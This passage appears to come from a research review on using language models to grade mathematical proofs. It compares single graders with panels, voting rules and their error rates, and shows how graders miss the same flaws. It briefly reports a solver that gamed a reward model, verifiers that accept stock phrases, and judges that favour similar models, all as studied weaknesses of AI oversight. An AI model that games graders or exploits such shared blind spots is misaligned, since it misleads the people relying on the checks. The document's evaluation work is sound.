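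Barkallah and colleagues also tested graders on papers by human mathematicians. They collected 100 papers posted between 2023 and 2025 whose authors later announced a correction to a particular lemma or theorem, for a total of 109 errors. The grader, GPT-5.4 mini, received the uncorrected paper and had to locate the errors. Even after eight runs, both whole-paper reading and modular checking missed about 40% of the known errors. Both also raised several other objections per paper. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never noticed, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

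The largest recent comparison comes from the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of number theory problems that drew 228 submissions in the summer of 2026. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, had mathematicians classify 137 written proofs as correct, partial or having major issues. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna then classified the same proofs. Their combined verdicts matched the mathematicians' 66.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Always choosing the most common verdict would have matched 39.4% of the time.

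Much of the disagreement was about how bad a flawed proof was. In 7.1% of all verdicts, a model graded a proof as correct when the mathematicians had not. No category, including "correct", held more than 39.4% of the proofs, so at least 60.6% were flawed. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of verdicts on flawed proofs that graded them as correct, was therefore at most about 12%, far below the 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBench.

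The graders here are newer, which may explain much of the improvement, but the two tests also differ in other ways. The problems here all involve explicit formulas for constants such as $\pi$, so a false formula is easy to detect numerically. The mathematicians also read AI-written summaries of each submission and gave special attention to the issues mentioned in them. If the summaries tended to leave out the same errors that the graders missed, the measured agreement is too high.

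Sorani and colleagues also gave the graders extra material from three model calls. One summarised the written proof and listed its problems, another did the same for any accompanying code, and a third compared the two summaries. This made the graders stricter but not more accurate. Wrong "correct" verdicts on written proofs fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of the total, but the share of verdicts that were harsher than the mathematicians' rose from 13.9% to 18.0%, and overall agreement fell to 63.3%.

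### Grading a proof of a new result

First Proof referees can consult the author's solution, but unsolved problems have no reference solution. Automated graders did poorly without one even on olympiad proofs with planted errors, where the best QWK was 0.53. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) covers 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and each of its 574 submissions received four reviews, all without a reference solution.

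*TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses a majority of three automated votes to grade proofs for 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science. In one run, the graders accepted 37 proofs by Claude Fable 5 (9.3%). Unless they also rejected hundreds of sound proofs, they must be much stricter with flawed proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro was on QEDBench. But if they wrongly accepted just 5% of flawed proofs, about half of the 37 acceptances would be errors.

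The benchmark also counts the challenges on which at least one of five runs produced an accepted proof, which raises the total to 62. Repeated runs give the solver more chances to find a sound proof, but also give the graders more chances to accept a bad one.

Most of the checking of OpenAI's 372 results happens after publication. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete machine-checked proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. There may be more errors, since specialists had had only a few days to read the collection.

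### BrokenArXiv: asking for proofs of false claims

BrokenArXiv, one of MathArena's benchmarks, avoids the need to check proofs by giving solvers false statements to prove. Any claimed proof must contain an error, so a grader can reject it without finding the error.

A grader who knows that a statement is false can mark any proof of it wrong without following the argument, however convincing the proof looks. A problem from First Proof can be changed to illustrate this. Several independent coins each land heads with probability $p$, and their weights add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of $p$ for which the total weight of the heads is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$. A false version would be to prove that this holds for every $p$. Two coins of equal weight with $p=0.6$ refute it. One head gives a total of only 0.5, so both coins must land heads, and the chance of that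 is $0.6^2=0.36$, less than the required 0.6.

Solvers also try to prove false claims on problems that weren't designed to mislead them. In the June round of First Proof, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer to Problem 1 and a false statement on Problem 8. Anyone who knew the right answers could have rejected both solutions without reading the proofs.

Someone must still establish that each claim is false and distinguish a claimed proof of it from a refusal or a proof of a corrected claim. The method also cannot measure how well a solver proves true claims, so a solver that refused every request would get a perfect score.

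Researchers could test graders the same way, by giving them proofs of false claims and counting every pass as a false acceptance. This would not measure false rejection, because none of the proofs would be sound. A grader might also do well by checking a few small cases and finding that the claim fails, without locating the faulty step. Checking cases would not have exposed the circular proof about $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt5)$, because the claim was true.

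## When is a panel of graders better than one?

A panel is better than a single grader when its members make different mistakes and the rule for combining their verdicts reduces the more serious kind of error. With the wrong rule, a panel can perform worse than its best member while costing more to run.

Researchers build panels by asking one model the same question several times, giving one model different prompts, or asking different models. Repeating the question is the simplest method, but it can only correct errors that vary from run to run. Different prompts can direct a model to different kinds of flaw, and different models may know different mathematics.

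### Four rules for combining verdicts

- *Majority* passes a proof if more than half of the verdicts accept it.
- *Unanimity* passes a proof only if every verdict accepts it, so one rejection is enough to fail it. Huang and colleagues call this pessimistic verification.
- A *threshold* rule passes a proof if at least $k$ of the $n$ verdicts accept it. Majority and unanimity are special cases.
- *Minimum score* gives the proof the lowest mark that any grader awarded.

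With a fixed pass mark, taking the lowest score has the same effect as requiring every grader to pass the proof, because the lowest score reaches the pass mark only if all the others do. Likewise, taking the median of three scores has the same effect as a majority vote.

The ideal case is a panel whose members make their errors independently. If each of $n$ graders accepts a certain proof with probability $q$, a threshold of $k$ passes it with probability

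$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^j(1-q)^{n-j}.$$

Suppose three graders each pass 20% of flawed proofs, and their errors are independent. All three pass a given flawed proof with probability $0.2^3=0.8\%$, and at least two pass it with probability $3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=10.4\%$. The table also shows the results for sound proofs, assuming each grader fails 10% of them.

| Rule | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
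|---|---|---|
| One grader | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Unanimity of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Majority voting reduces both errors here, while requiring unanimity nearly eliminates one and almost triples the other. But majority voting helps only if each grader is right more than half the time. On QEDBench, Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of flawed proofs, and a majority of three independent graders with that error rate would pass 84% of them.

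Real graders often miss the same flaws, so a real panel gains less than these figures suggest (see the next section).

### Asking the same model again

A model may give different verdicts when asked twice about the same proof, so each proof has its own probability of acceptance. Repeated calls measure that probability more precisely but don't change it. If a model misses a certain flaw 80% of the time, a majority vote of three calls accepts the proof 90% of the time, and a majority vote of a hundred calls almost always does. If acceptance must be unanimous, three calls accept the proof 51% of the time and twelve calls only 7%, because one call that finds the flaw is enough to reject it.

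Requiring unanimity also makes the panel less likely to accept sound proofs. If each of twelve calls independently accepts a particular sound proof 95% of the time, all twelve accept it only 54% of the time.

On 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, Huang and colleagues found that extra grading calls barely changed the results of majority voting but steadily improved the results of requiring unanimity. Majority voting helped a little more on the Open Proof Corpus, where it raised agreement with experts by 1 to 4 percentage points.

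A panel can use any threshold between majority and unanimity, or one more lenient than either. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, choose a threshold by first limiting false rejections. They reason that sound proofs of hard problems are rare and that losing one is a serious loss. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, for 16 verdicts on each proof. The table shows the share of flawed proofs rejected at the best threshold that rejected no more than 5% of sound ones.

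| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Separate votes on each objection | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict failed too many sound proofs. A yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust, so the only way to stay within the limit on such errors was to pass every proof. Sixteen votes allow an adjustable threshold, such as failing a proof only if at least 14 votes reject it. But raising the threshold to fail fewer sound proofs also passes more flawed ones, and the benefit of adding votes levelled off.

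The method in the last row of the table uses some calls to search the whole proof, then smaller and smaller parts of it, for possible errors. The model then votes 16 times on whether each proposed error is real and serious, and the proof fails if enough votes confirm any one of them. On the First Proof solutions, this beat voting on the whole proof at every computing budget the team tried, probably because judging one specific objection is easier than deciding whether a long proof contains any error.

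These results are probably optimistic. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the three sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 sound proofs, so the 5% limit allows two false rejections in the first set and one in each of the others. The team also chose each threshold using the same proofs it tested on, whereas a real user has to set the threshold in advance.

An expert who checks every accepted proof must read an average of 1 divided by the grader's precision to find a sound one. If one proof in ten is sound, an expert without a grader reads ten proofs for each sound one. At the First Proof rates, with 5% false rejection, a vote of 16 graders reduces that to about seven, and voting on each objection reduces it to about five.

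Many rounds of review can still miss an error. Nie and colleagues report that their method found a mistake in an early version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers had missed the mistake, as had twelve rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro.

### Giving one model different prompts

Naik and colleagues tested whether a set of prompts could make small models grade as well as large ones. Two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models graded olympiad proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme. The team measured balanced accuracy and *self-consistency*, the share of proofs on which three calls with the same prompt gave the same verdict.

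The small models were closer to the large ones in accuracy than in self-consistency. Averaged over three prompts and three collections of proofs, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low reasoning setting. The gap in self-consistency reached 25 points.

Most of the accuracy gap came from false acceptance, which was 13.3 points higher on average for the small models. The two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

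The team examined flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B had passed and found two common patterns. Sometimes the model repeated the flawed argument and accepted it. For example, one proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the model reproduced the step without examining it further. At other times the model repaired the proof without saying so. When a solver had left out a key justification, the model supplied its own and passed the proof.

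A stricter prompt that required step-by-step evaluation reduced false acceptance almost to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many sound proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy on a high reasoning setting dropped by 27.3 points. The team suggests that the models rejected sound proofs because they missed justifications given elsewhere in the proof.

They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and refine prompts that targeted particular kinds of error. One prompt finds errors by using the model's habit of silently repairing proofs. It tells the model to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any real repair.

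With twelve such prompts together, GPT-OSS-120B found the correct error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 with the strictest prompt alone. However, GPT-5 mini produced the reference list of correct errors, and the team checked only 15 of its entries.

Those twelve prompts would make a bad unanimous panel, because a proof would have to pass all twelve, and some of them failed more than a third of sound proofs on their own.

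The final panel uses more balanced prompts. It makes 12 calls, five with the same general prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts. One specialised prompt checks the conditions of every theorem the proof uses, and another compares what the proof shows with what the problem asks. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it. It therefore fails if all five general calls reject it, and even if all five accept it, at least three specialised calls must also accept it.

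On ProofBench, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. This accuracy gain is 9.7 points, but the paper gives 9.1 as the largest. The panel also helped the other three small models, although the team had tuned it only on GPT-OSS-120B.

On IMO-GradingBench, the panel version of GPT-OSS-120B failed 14% of sound proofs, the lowest rate of any grader. It also passed 14% of flawed proofs, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low setting. The best single grader at catching errors, GPT-5.2 on its high setting, did much better, passing only 5%. The panel's results may be slightly inflated, because the benchmark includes the 200 proofs that the team used to design the panel.

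Using the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the panel on both measures, even with the threshold chosen afterwards to suit it, so the panel's gain did not come just from making 12 calls. One long prompt containing all the instructions did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

Repeating one prompt does little for consistency. Suppose each of 12 identical calls accepts a proof with probability 2/3. On average eight calls accept it, which is the threshold, so the panel passes the proof 63% of the time. Three runs of the panel would all agree 30% of the time, slightly less often than three single calls (33%). The specialised prompts cover different things, so their votes are likely to be less correlated.

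### Three cheap models against two expensive ones

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared a panel of three cheap open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, with two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Every grader saw a reference solution but no marking scheme for the problem. They could award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and 6 was a pass.

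Grayzel chose the three cheap models using a sample of 200 proofs, partly because their biases offset each other. On average, Gemma's marks were about 0.5 points too high and DeepSeek's about 0.8 points too low. The table gives results on 200 other proofs, with costs at May 2026 prices.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | Kappa | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
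| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three cheap models | 85.5% | 0.67 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Reject everything | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

GPT-OSS did about as well as Opus at a hundredth of the price. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 2 points in Opus's favour to 6 points in GPT-OSS's, so the sample is too small to show which is better, but GPT-OSS was unlikely to be much worse.

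This differs from Naik and colleagues' result, in which small models did clearly worse. A plausible reason is that Naik's graders had no reference solution. But the two studies also used different models, measures of accuracy and pass marks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reference solution.

The majority vote did not beat its best member. It agreed with experts slightly less often than GPT-OSS alone and cost five times as much. Averaged over four runs, GPT-OSS's agreement with experts fell to 85.1% and the majority's rose to 87.4%, but DeepSeek's was still higher at 88.1%.

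### What unanimity gains and loses

Grayzel then ran the three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs, of which experts had passed 341 and failed 659. The published rates imply these numbers of errors:

| Grader or rule | False acceptances | False rejections | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 | 80.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 | 87.3% |
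| Majority | 107 | 30 | 86.3% |
| Unanimity | 45 | 76 | 87.9% |

Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a proof, instead of a majority, removes about 62 false acceptances and adds about 46 false rejections. Overall agreement rises by only 1.6 points, which could be chance, but the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises from 74% to 86%.

If the three models had erred independently, they would have unanimously passed only about three flawed proofs instead of 45. Part of the difference comes from the marking scale. Experts had given 4 or 5 points to 32 of the 45 proofs, and the graders couldn't award those marks. A grader that judged a proof mostly right had to choose between 1, which fails, and 6, which passes.

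Some of the other disagreements may also be borderline. When GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without access to the earlier grades, its grades matched the experts' on 22 and the panel's on 18.

The strictest member largely determines what a unanimous panel accepts. Requiring Gemma to agree with DeepSeek and GPT-OSS changed the verdict on only one of the 1,000 proofs, but made grading more expensive.

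Running one model three times and accepting a proof only when all three verdicts were positive also worked fairly well. On the 200-proof sample, this raised GPT-OSS's agreement with experts from an average of 85.1% for single runs to 88.8%, for a total cost of $0.96. Taking the majority verdict from the same three runs gave 84.7% agreement, no better than a single run. GPT-OSS's gain therefore came from the stricter rule and required no other models.

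Before grading the 600 proofs not used in any earlier sample, Grayzel predicted that unanimity would agree with the experts more often than the other panel rules. Unanimity and majority both agreed with the experts 87.3% of the time, though unanimity again had higher precision (86% against 78%).

On ProofBench (94 sound proofs and 341 flawed ones), requiring a unanimous vote led to about 14 fewer false acceptances than a majority vote but 22 more false rejections, so overall agreement was lower (89.4% against 91.3%). DeepSeek, which was much too strict on this benchmark, caused most of the extra rejections.

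The order of the single graders also reversed on ProofBench. DeepSeek went from best to worst by kappa (0.72 to 0.61), and Gemma went from worst to best (0.60 to 0.73). The majority vote scored 0.71 on the first collection and 0.75 on ProofBench.

The best member of a panel of different models may grade as well as the whole panel, but the user often doesn't know in advance which member that will be. This is perhaps the best argument for using such a panel.

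### MathArena's jury for USAMO 2026

MathArena used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to award marks instead of verdicts to solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2026 (Dekoninck and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*). The graders could run code to check algebra and test claims numerically. Before grading, Gemini rewrote every proof in a standard format so that style would not influence the marks.

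If the three marks were within one point of each other, the solution was supposed to get the lowest one. Otherwise, each grader saw all three evaluations and tried to resolve the disagreement, and the solution got the lowest of the revised marks. Marks of 7, 7 and 6 would give a 6 immediately, while 7, 7 and 3 would lead to a second round. If the third grader still gave a 3, the solution would get a 3.

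Because of a bug, the pipeline skipped the second round when the marks were within two points of each other, so marks of 7, 7 and 5 gave a 5 without any discussion. The team still recommends skipping the second round only when the marks are within one point.

The team chose the lowest mark because, in their experience, model graders are too generous. But if three unbiased graders make independent, roughly normal errors with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of their marks is 0.85 points too low on average. The rule therefore works best when graders are too generous by about that much.

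People then reviewed every solution. The table covers the three solvers that also served as graders, and compares their final scores with the scores given by the jury and by each grader alone.

| Solver | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Gemini alone | Claude alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
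| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Human review changed the jury's scores very little. The percentages fit a total of 168 points, or four attempts at each problem. If so, the jury's total was off by one point for two of these solvers and correct for the third. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total, but the team reports that the jury and the reviewers also gave the same mark to almost every individual solution.

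The jury corrected large errors by two of its members. On a 100-point scale, Gemini alone would have scored Claude's solutions 19 points too high, and Claude alone would have scored them 12 points too high. But GPT-5.4 alone was as accurate as the jury. As in Grayzel's test, the panel protected against choosing a bad grader but did not improve on the best one.

The human review was not fully independent of the jury. Reviewers could read the jury's explanations, which may have drawn their marks towards the jury's. On the two geometry problems, many solutions contained pages of algebra, so the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every error and mainly checked that similar errors lost the same number of points. If all three models missed an error on these problems, the reviewers probably missed it too.

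The jury's accuracy was measured with marking schemes that people had carefully edited. Gemini drafted the schemes, but the team found several inadequate and heavily revised most of them. Small wording problems in the schemes still misled the graders and caused many of their disagreements with the reviewers.

### When a grader returns no verdict

A panel that must be unanimous can fail just because one grader doesn't answer. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a system that searched for a proof for an open problem about error-correcting codes. The system reported success only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all accepted the proof.

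The panel rejected all twelve attempts that reached it. In ten of those cases, the call to Claude had returned an error or an answer that the software could not read, and the system recorded this as a rejection. Even a correct proof would have been rejected in those cases. The stored results looked just like genuine unanimous rejections, so nothing alerted the people running the system.

When every grader must accept a proof for it to pass, even a low rate of failed calls matters. If each of three calls fails to return a verdict 2% of the time and the software counts failures as rejections, the panel rejects about 6% of all proofs because of failed calls alone. It is safer to record a missing verdict separately and repeat the call, as Grayzel did.

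The same runs also show why more than one grader might be useful. Gemini accepted three of the twelve attempts, each of which claimed to solve the open problem, and GPT-5.4 rejected all three. With Gemini as the only grader, the system would have announced a solution three times.

No expert has settled which verdicts on those attempts were correct. Gemini had also written most of the twelve proofs, so a single grader other than Gemini might have been enough to prevent the announcements, but Xu and colleagues did not test that.

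### Matching the rule to the cost of an error

The right rule depends on how costly a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection. Call this ratio $c$, and let $s$ be the share of proofs that are sound. On Grayzel's 1,000 proofs, moving from majority to unanimity lowered the false acceptance rate from 16.2% to 6.8% and raised the false rejection rate from 8.8% to 22.3%. With those rates, unanimity costs less overall when $0.094\,c\,(1-s)>0.135\,s$, or roughly

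$$c>1.4\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

About a third of those proofs were sound, so unanimity was the better choice if a false acceptance was at least three quarters as bad as a false rejection. If 90% of the proofs were sound, as they might be with a strong solver on olympiad problems, a false acceptance would have to be about 13 times as bad for unanimity to be better. On ProofBench, the 1.4 in the formula becomes 5.7, so a user should measure the error rates on proofs similar to the ones the panel will grade.

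Requiring every grader to accept a proof suits a system that acts on accepted proofs without anyone reading them, for example by announcing a result or reusing a lemma in later proofs. This rule needs graders that rarely reject correct proofs, because a single rejection is enough to block a proof.

If experts will read every accepted proof, a false acceptance wastes some of their time, while a false rejection could make them miss a discovery. It then makes more sense to set a limit on false rejections and choose a threshold that meets it, even if the panel passes many flawed proofs.

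Majority voting is a reasonable choice when accepting a flawed proof and rejecting a sound one both matter, and each grader is usually right on both kinds of proof. For ranking solutions by their marks, the median is a better starting point than the minimum unless the graders are known to be too generous. On Grayzel's 1,000 proofs, the median of the three marks had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the experts' marks, compared with 0.73 for the minimum.

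## How often do different graders miss the same error?

Graders miss the same errors much more often than they would by chance. For example, the three cheap models that Grayzel tested unanimously passed 45 flawed proofs, compared with the three or so expected if their errors were independent.

A *shared blind spot* is a flaw that several graders, or a solver and its grader, miss together. For example, all seven QEDBench graders missed the circularity in the proof about $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt5)$. Graders can miss the same flaw without communicating, although their agreement can look like collusion.

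No study of proof graders appears to have found graders deliberately coordinating to pass proofs they recognised as flawed. Most studies could not have found this, because each grader worked in a separate call and never saw the other verdicts. The members of MathArena's jury did exchange evaluations, but only when they disagreed and only because the pipeline required it.

### Why graders make the same mistakes

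Different models are trained on much of the same text. If textbooks and forums often quote a theorem without one of its conditions, several models may learn it that way, and none of them will flag a proof that ignores the condition.

A model can also pick up mistakes by training on another model's output. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, for example, Dekoninck and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on the larger Qwen3.6-35B's answers to almost 6,000 research-level questions. Any consistent mistake left in those answers could pass to the smaller model.

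Shared conventions are another likely reason graders miss the same error. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) describes a chemistry question on which four models from different companies all gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, the usual textbook unit. The expected answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram.

The same writing may also impress different graders. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) warns that polishing an argument can make a gap harder to notice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated verifiers, describes a solver trained to score highly on a process reward model. When researchers rephrased the solver's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

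The same review reports that models checking answers sometimes accept a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as a correct response. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of such responses and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, although they come from different companies. GPT-4o accepted only 14.6%, so this weakness is not universal.

### What a small blind spot does to a panel

Three independent graders that each pass 20% of flawed proofs would unanimously pass only 0.8% of them. Now suppose that 10% of flawed proofs contain an error that none of the three can see. Each grader still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one ninth of the remaining 90%. If the errors on that remainder are independent, all three graders pass

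$$0.10+0.90\times\left(\tfrac19\right)^3\approx 10.1\%$$

of flawed proofs, almost 13 times as many as before. A majority vote suffers much less, going from 10.4% to 13.1%. Requiring unanimity gets most of its apparent power from the assumption of independence, so it loses the most when that assumption fails.

Adding graders with the same blind spot hardly helps. A fourth grader would lower the chance that all of them miss an error from 10.12% to 10.01%, and adding more could never bring it below 10%.

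A blind spot also limits the panel's precision. Let $s$ be the share of proofs that are sound and $b$ the share of flawed proofs whose error is invisible to every grader. Even if the graders never reject a sound proof, precision cannot exceed

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,b}.$$

Han (2026) proves this limit in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* for any series of checks that must all accept. When $s$ and $b$ are both 10%, the limit is 53%. In the example above, one grader reaches 36% and three reach 52%, so a fourth can add almost nothing.

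Extra checks also lose value when every flaw has some chance of being caught. The first check removes the errors that are easiest to catch, so the next one faces those that are hardest to catch. In one of Han's calculations, half of the answers are correct, each check passes 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between two verdicts on a wrong answer is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be correct. With the correlation, the figure is 95.3%, so the share of wrong answers is about 20 times as high.

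More checks can make the accepted answers less reliable if the checks also reject correct answers. In an example from Han, the average check passes 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The first few checks raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. But wrong answers that pass nearly every check are more common than correct answers that do, so after enough checks most of the remaining answers are wrong. The example uses invented inputs, so it doesn't show how often real proof graders behave this way.

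### The effective number of votes

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent graders whose average verdict would be as reliable as that of the actual panel. For $n$ graders whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

$\rho$ is the average correlation between the verdicts of each pair of graders, with a wrong verdict counted as 1 and a right one as 0. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the same definition in different notation, taken from the statistics of survey sampling. A panel of $n$ graders counts as $n$ votes if their verdicts are uncorrelated and as one vote if they are perfectly correlated. A very large panel approaches $1/\rho$ votes, so if $\rho$ is 0.5, even a thousand graders count as no more than two votes.

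In the example with the 10% blind spot, the correlation on flawed proofs is 0.44, so the three graders count as 1.6 independent votes. The 1.6 figure describes how much the average of their verdicts varies. It can't be used to calculate how often all three miss the same flaw, because that depends on how their errors overlap. Raising each grader's miss rate of 0.2 to the power 1.6 gives about 8%, but the panel actually passes 10.1% of flawed proofs.

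### Forty-five proofs instead of three

Grayzel's results make it possible to measure the overlap for real proof graders. Of the 659 proofs that experts had failed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about 63, GPT-OSS-120B about 120 and Gemma-4-31B about 183. With independent errors, the number that got past all three would be about

$$659\times\frac{63}{659}\times\frac{120}{659}\times\frac{183}{659}\approx 3.2.$$

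The actual number was 45, or 14 times as many.

The graders also often passed the same flawed proofs. Of the 63 flawed proofs that DeepSeek passed, GPT-OSS passed about 46 and Gemma about 59. If the graders erred independently, those numbers would be about 11 and 17. The three pairwise correlations on flawed proofs range from 0.46 to 0.52, which makes the panel equivalent to about 1.5 independent graders.

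Grayzel's figures imply that the same three models also all passed about 7 of the 341 flawed proofs in ProofBench, a different collection. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number would be 0.15. Seven is a small number of proofs, but it is nearly 50 times the expected number.

The one benefit of correlated errors is that a unanimous panel rejects fewer sound proofs. If the three models had made independent errors on the 341 sound proofs in the first collection, the panel would have rejected about 106 of them. It rejected 76, because the models often objected to the same proofs. Multiplying the models' separate error rates therefore overstates both how many flaws a unanimous panel catches and how many sound proofs it rejects.

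### Subtle flaws and doubtful marks

An overlap this large could arise even if the models share no false belief, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose a fifth of flaws are subtle, and each grader misses 70% of those and 7.5% of the rest. Each grader again misses 20% overall. Even if the graders' errors are independent among the subtle flaws and among the rest, all three miss 6.9% of the flaws.

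To estimate how many flawed proofs will get through, a user only needs to know how often the graders all miss the same error. Why they miss it matters when choosing a remedy. A grader with different training might catch an error that comes from a common misconception, but it may do no better on a flaw that is hard for anyone to spot, including mathematicians.

Some of the 45 proofs are also borderline, including 32 with expert marks of 4 or 5, which the graders couldn't award. The other 13 are among the benchmark's roughly 500 proofs with marks from 0 to 3. Excluding the 32 borderline proofs, the three graders wrongly accepted at most 31, 88 and 151 proofs. If their errors were independent, at most about two of the 500 proofs would get past all three. The coarse scale therefore explains much of the excess, but 13 is still well above two.

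The experts may also have been wrong about some proofs. GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 proofs and agreed with the experts on 15 and with the panel on 10. If the same proportion held for all 45, about 27 would remain clear mistakes by the panel. But GPT-5.5 may miss the same errors as the other models, so its agreement with the panel is weak evidence against the experts. Grades from a second mathematician would be better evidence.

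### What larger studies found on other tasks

Researchers have studied correlated errors on a much larger scale, mostly in models that answer questions or classify text. These studies help explain which models err together, but their error rates don't carry over to proof grading.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on matching résumés to jobs. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guesses among the wrong options would match one third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

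Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made the same mistakes more often. Pairs of accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. The questions themselves may explain part of this, since a good multiple-choice question includes a wrong answer that also tempts people.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This made weaker models look better than they were, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the model that supplied the key had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key.

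In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. They measured similarity from the same models' multiple-choice answers, using a statistic that has the same form as Cohen's kappa but allows for each model's accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. The correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

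In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version, Llama got 51% correct and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so it isn't clear whether the trend has continued.

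Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families (groups of models from one developer). They classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

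To test whether ambiguous sentences could explain this, Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates on items of similar difficulty. Across three datasets, difficulty accounted for 13% to 34% of the gap in accuracy between the real and simulated panels. The rest is unexplained, although the test measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and models may find different items hard.

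Asking the nine judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. If the same happened with proofs, longer explanations from a panel would not mean that its members had checked the argument independently.

Liu's study had a panel of four models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, solve problems rather than grade solutions. According to the paper's case study, all four gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 graduate science questions and on none of 530 mathematics questions. Two of those six answers were correct but in an unexpected format, which leaves four real shared errors, or 2% of the science questions.

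In its main results, the same paper reports a unanimous error rate of 0.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark, 1.4% on school arithmetic problems and 4.0% on OlympiadBench. The olympiad rate is higher than the science rate, which makes the mathematics result less reassuring, though some of the olympiad cases may also be formatting problems.

Agreement between solvers is also better evidence of correctness than agreement between graders. Two solvers that make different mistakes usually arrive at different answers, so a matching answer suggests that both are right. Graders only accept or reject a proof, so two graders can make different mistakes and still give the same verdict.

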